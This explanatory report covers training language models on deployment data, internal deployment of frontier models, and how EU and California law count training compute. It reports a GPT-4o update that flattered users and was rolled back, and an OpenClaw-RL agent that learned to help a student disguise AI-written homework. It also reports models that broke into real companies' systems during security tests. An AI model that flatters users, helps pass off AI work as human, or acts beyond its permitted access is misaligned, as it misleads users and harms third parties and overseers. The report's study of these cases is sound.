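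The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

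In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI favored the A/B and automated test results over their impressions and released the update.

On Sunday, April 27, after two days of wider use, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It had been monitoring user feedback, among other signals. Real use exposed the problem, consistent with Cursor's argument, but only after the ratings had helped cause it and the test users had approved the new version. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over this kind of behavior even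 when A/B results look good.

### Learning from the next reply

A thumbs-down doesn't indicate what the model should have done. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to recover that information from whatever follows each action, such as a user's complaint after a response or an error after a command. Their system, first released in March 2026, uses both kinds of feedback to train a model while it continues to serve requests.

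A judge model reads each action and what came next, then rates the action several times as good, bad or neutral. The majority rating becomes a reward of 1, −1 or 0. The judge also checks whether the user's reply contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" produces a reward but contains no correction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint.

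The model then learns to assign the same probabilities without the hint as it does with the hint, as in Cursor's training of Composer 2.5, except that here the hint comes from the user instead of the training software.

A poor hint can make the model favor completely different text, which destabilizes training. The system therefore compares the model's four most likely tokens with and without each of several hints, and selects the hint with the most overlap. In one test with a 32-billion-parameter model, learning users' preferences took about 12.5 sessions with this method and 16.1 with randomly chosen hints.

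In the main experiment, a language model played three users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in the first message. Learning counted as complete when the agent's first response satisfied a user in three consecutive sessions.

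| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The memory tools, which leave the weights unchanged, did as well as training when each user had a separate model. Training did better only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the users' aims are related. The shared model may also have learned sooner because it trained after every 16 samples, which three users supply faster than one.

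The preferences were also very simple. A grading response passed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a friendly comment had to include a phrase such as "well done!". The results show that a small model can pick up habits of style from a few conversations, but not that it can learn a difficult task that way. In the student's case, the agent also learned to help disguise AI-written homework, which satisfied the user but which a teacher would probably object to.

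### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that labs are discarding their most valuable data. By his estimate, 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to inference, and almost none of that work improves the model. Labs can learn only from deployment what happens inside the organizations that use a model, what those organizations want from it, and which mistakes it tends to make. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies but is never allowed to do an internship.

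He also presents the opposing case, that training in enough simulated environments might teach a model to pick up any job within a session. An employee may need six months to become useful, but a model could hold that much experience in a long enough context. Inefficient learning during training would then matter less, because developers spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

Patel doubts that context can keep growing in this way, and thinks that compressing experience into the weights helps a model generalize. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when served at longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Cursor's Composer is a partial answer to these doubts. Cassano says it has a context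 of 200,000 tokens but can work through millions by relying on its own summaries.

Other researchers are also divided. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks it can be solved. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning as it goes.

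Dwarkesh Patel complained in an essay that a model learns his style during a session and then loses it. Zvi Mowshowitz, responding in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks better tools and more effort would fix much of that. Lambert likewise thinks that features for remembering past chats can solve much of the problem. Lambert doesn't want companies to offer true continual learning to the public, because the closest existing example is the social media feed, and an AI model would have a stronger optimizer and far more intimate conversations to work with.

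The published experiments support the skeptics on matters of taste. In OpenClaw-RL, a memory tool matched training the model for each user, and Cursor's live training produced gains of a few percent in a model that had learned its main skills elsewhere. Neither experiment tested Patel's harder cases, such as learning over several months how a particular company works. Some labs do train on data from users' interactions, so the claim that labs throw it away is too strong, but how much they gain is not public.

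### Permission to train and evidence of reinforcement learning

How a lab uses conversations depends partly on who the customer is. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, sets out the rules for individuals, and its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* sets out those for organizations.

| Type of OpenAI customer | Training on conversations by default | What the customer can change |
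|---|---|---|
| Individuals using ChatGPT | Yes | Can opt out |
| Organizations using ChatGPT, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers | No | Must explicitly opt in to share data |
| Developers using the API, which connects their software to the models | No | Can opt in through a dashboard |

These defaults weaken Patel's complaint about waste. The knowledge he values most is about what goes on inside organizations, and OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' data unless they choose to share it. A lab that wanted to learn from such work would first have to persuade its customers to opt in.

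Companies also have to follow their written rules internally. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent called Grok Bot in August. The investigation alone doesn't show that confidential data reached SpaceX.

A lab with permission to train on conversations can use them in several ways. OpenAI says ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, which could mean imitating good answers, writing new practice tasks or training a reward model. Its account of the GPT-4o update confirms that it has used users' ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. But in the procedure it describes, the model writes new responses during training, and those are scored using the reward signals. Users' ratings can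 therefore influence a model even if none of their sessions are used as rollouts.

Cursor says it uses the sessions it collects from customers directly as training rollouts. If it applies the reward to every token the model wrote, as is usual, the reward also applies to any reasoning in those sessions. OpenAI has not said whether it scores and reinforces the reasoning traces ChatGPT produces for users.

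## Where research ends and deployment begins in a frontier lab

AI companies used to train a model, evaluate it, release it and serve it to customers, in that order, and the weights changed only during training. Cursor's five-hour updates already break this order because customers' sessions help train the next checkpoint, and the boundaries between the other stages have weakened too. Many legal duties still begin at release.

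### Four stages that overlap

Training and serving can use the same hardware and software. A model generates a rollout by the same calculation it uses to answer a customer, and open-source training libraries commonly generate rollouts with vLLM or SGLang, which companies also use to serve models. Ord points out that once a frontier model is trained, a lab can use the same chips to run copies of it, and he cites Amodei's estimate that there could be millions. Someone who knew only that a data center was generating text couldn't tell whether the text was going to customers or to a grader.

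Labs now start using models before they release them. Internal deployment means making a model available only within the company that developed it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives several examples. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI six months before its public release, and Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally while it was still in late-stage training. The paper also cites a report covering February and March 2026, in which the evaluation organization METR estimated that the labs' most advanced internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones on average.

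A model in internal use can help build its successor or improve its own training. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and the company says AlphaEvolve made training those models more efficient. OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of its own models in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

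Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they think agents can manage, so the 46% is not a share of all research at OpenAI. But the spending shows that internal use is now a large activity, and it fits none of the four stages. The weights don't change while an agent debugs a training run, and no customer receives the output. The agent's code may still shape the next model, and a lab can train on the session record, as SpaceXAI and Cursor did with programmers' sessions for Grok 4.5.

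Training can also affect the outside world before a lab releases the model. In Cursor's live training, the rollouts are edits to customers' real code. Simulated environments prevent this only if developers properly isolate them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. These were evaluations rather than training rollouts, and some of the models may already have been public. But an unreleased model would have had the same access and could also have caused harm.

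### Inference for customers and inference for training

In his October 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, Ord asks where labs will spend additional inference. They can use it to answer customers better or to produce material for training, and he expects different consequences from each. He approximates the total compute a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

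where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in pre-training, d the number of questions customers ask, and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4 he takes N as a trillion, D as 10 trillion and I as a thousand. Deployment then overtakes pre-training after 10 billion questions. The formula leaves out constant factors. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating one, so the real figure would be nearer 30 billion.

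Past that point, when deployment makes up nearly all of the total compute, using ten times as many tokens per answer raises the total nearly tenfold. Ten times as much pre-training compute raises it only about threefold, because developers usually split the increase between data and model size, and only the larger model increases the compute needed for each answer.

If most new inference goes to customers, Ord expects new models to arrive more gradually. If a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the lab can perform only 1% as many tasks with the same chips on the day the model is ready. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to examine them before they had large effects. Stolen or openly released weights would also be worth less, because whoever held them would still have to pay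 for inference. The exception is someone who needs only a few answers, for example about biological weapons, and could pay for a weaker model to think for a very long time.

Customers who paid more would get more capable AI, and because each answer would cost more to produce, smaller companies might find it easier to compete. Inference can also run in many separate places, whereas large training runs benefit from a single site. Governments that try to track AI by watching the biggest data centers, or to slow it by controlling chip exports, would therefore have less influence.

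If labs use the new inference compute for training instead, the effects are harder to predict. They might use reasoning models to write better pre-training text, which would mostly revive the older kind of scaling. If AlphaGo Zero's loop worked for language models, progress could speed up a lot. In either case, more of the improvement would be hidden from outsiders.

Ord treats these as pure cases but expects labs to do both, so the consequences he describes for customers and for secrecy could occur together.

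### Which rollouts count towards a compute threshold

European and Californian law both use training compute to identify the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 27, 2026. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission can amend the threshold and can designate models below it. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

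*Recital 111* of the Act, which explains the threshold, counts activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Neither the recital nor the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) names reinforcement learning. But the guidelines' general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to changing its weights, and this includes reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 10^26 operations of post-training, which is ten times the European threshold before counting any pre-training.

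Developers must also count the compute used to generate samples they discard. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must include the compute for all 100. Discarded samples can account for most of the compute in rejection sampling. The guidelines approximate training as six operations per parameter for each token, and generation takes about two. If every sample has the same length, generating 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. The 90 rejected samples account for 180 of the 260 units, or 69%.

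The guidelines also let a developer leave out some compute, such as that used for evaluations, failed experiments in data generation, and research that helps the model only through what people learn from it.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts by name |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
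| Training a reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering customers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It can naturally be read to include the rollouts sampled for reinforcement learning, since generating them uses a large part of that stage's computing. It is less clear whether the definition also includes traces that a different model generated for a student model to imitate.

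The European compute count excludes the teacher's training, even if the teacher and student are the same model. This creates a possible gap for methods like Microsoft AI's self-distillation. Read literally, the exclusion could remove the compute for the earlier reinforcement learning run, leaving only the compute used to write the traces and train on them. The general rule suggests that the earlier run should count, because it clearly contributed to the model's capabilities.

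When Cursor does live training on a customer's session, the same computation has both served the customer and produced a rollout. If that computation counts as generating private training data, some of the compute used to serve customers becomes training compute. The guidelines don't cover this case, though developers following them should keep tracking a model's compute throughout its life, including after release.

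Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. Ord says a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times as much inference compute for a task. He doesn't argue for abandoning thresholds, because models with more training can also think longer and are still likely to be the most capable. He wants regulators to test models with generous inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already has developers consider inference compute.

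### Research compute outside the final run

A threshold for one model also misses most of a lab's research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, 9.6% of it on those final runs. The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax published their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Over roughly a year, Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs, and MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs.

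The rest of the money paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most training runs from published details, and the result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures measure spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, the final runs' share of computation is probably higher. OpenAI's figure predates most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

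Denain and Wu's definition of the final run is narrower than the definition of training compute in European law. They count synthetic data generation among the other research costs, whereas the European guidelines would add it to the model's total if the data stayed private. The two definitions could give quite different compute figures for the same model.

If most of the work happens outside any one model's training, regulators could set rules for the company rather than the model. Ord thinks the secrecy of training with inference strengthens the case for company-level rules. California's law partly takes this approach with its revenue test, but it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

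### Duties before release

A developer's duties under EU law can begin before a model exists. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations or learning that it will. Since labs plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on.

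These rules are written for models that a developer means to put on the market. Pistillo calls it an open question whether they also cover models that stay inside the company. One argument that they do is that the Act applies to AI systems a company puts into service, which may include systems for its own use. If a developer builds its model into such a system, the Act treats the model as being on the market. A research agent with access to code and computing power would be such a system. The Act may also apply when employees in the EU use the system or its output, even if the system runs elsewhere.

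Two exemptions in the Act weigh against covering internal use. The first is for models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The second is for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo thinks these justify exempting only some internal use. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page summarizes a memorandum that interprets the second exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, it would no longer apply to an agent the lab is already using.

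The European Commission treats a lab's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. An agent that writes code for a lab's next public model might meet that test. So far, labs have only guidelines to go by, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the AI Act.

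California covers internal use more directly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Large developers must publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public transparency report for a new model is due only at deployment, which the state defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.

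The incident reporting rules also cover events inside the lab, but the threshold is high. They apply to death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, and to some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in during a test, without injuries or deception, would probably not have to be reported.

### Whether a lab could hide its best model

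Ord's argument about transparency rests on four claims, some of them implicit. A lab can make its leading model much more capable by using inference during training. It can do this without releasing the model. European law requires oversight only when the model reaches the EU market, even though the inference counts towards the law's threshold. Outsiders learn what a model can do mainly by using it.

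If all of this holds, a company could make its best model much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. Policymakers could not tell whether progress was speeding up or they needed emergency measures. The public would have no chance to try the model and adjust its views, so the eventual release would come as a greater shock. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them soon.

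Ordinary reinforcement learning made R1-Zero a strong reasoner before anyone outside DeepSeek had used the model. The claim about capability therefore doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero's loop working for language models, or on reinforcement learning scaling better than Ord estimates.

His account of the law was already overstated when he published it. The European guidelines, issued three months earlier, can require a notice before training ends, at least for a model headed for the market. California now also collects summaries about internal use. These rules only partly fill the gap. The European notice must report how much compute a model will use, which is a poor guide to what it can do. California's summaries are confidential, so some officials may know that a powerful model exists while the public does not.

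Competition also limits secrecy, because a lab earns nothing from customers until it offers them the model. METR's two-month gap suggests that, at least in early 2026, labs didn't hold their best models back for long. But labs also have a reason to wait, since a model that speeds up their own research is valuable even without customers. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report supports Ord's worry about hidden models, but it also shows that the public can learn about them through employees.

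Disclosure also helps competitors. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can save on experiments just by learning that something is possible. Publishing an unreleased model's abilities, and especially the plans for improving it, would give rivals that information early. This is a good reason to let regulators or independent evaluators see more than the public does.

### Evaluators inside the labs and rules for training

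Frontier labs have begun to admit outside evaluators on terms the labs set. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

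An evaluator inside the company can study a model during training or internal use, which addresses Ord's worry better than a test just before release. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators are there at the companies' invitation, so a lab that didn't want scrutiny could decline it.

Public authorities have started to use the powers they do have. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission could investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. On August 29, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Developers of some of the most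 advanced models reportedly received these requests.

Amodei proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would regulate training and internal use directly, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by not releasing a model.

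David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover, and established labs can absorb the cost of assessments and delays more easily than a new competitor can. A revenue test like California's would exempt small companies, but not a well-funded rival.

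The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates objected to an earlier bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress, because they found it weaker than the main bill already there. Under Anthropic's version, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove for an unfinished model, whose abilities may change before the case is heard.

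The waiting period would be about as long as the lead METR measured between internal and public models, so a lab might release a model to customers before it could use the model for its own research, the reverse of the present order. Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as one model helping to build the next. An agent that designs its successor's training run clearly counts. But in reinforcement learning, every checkpoint generates the rollouts that train the next one, and a rule that covered this too would stop the training.
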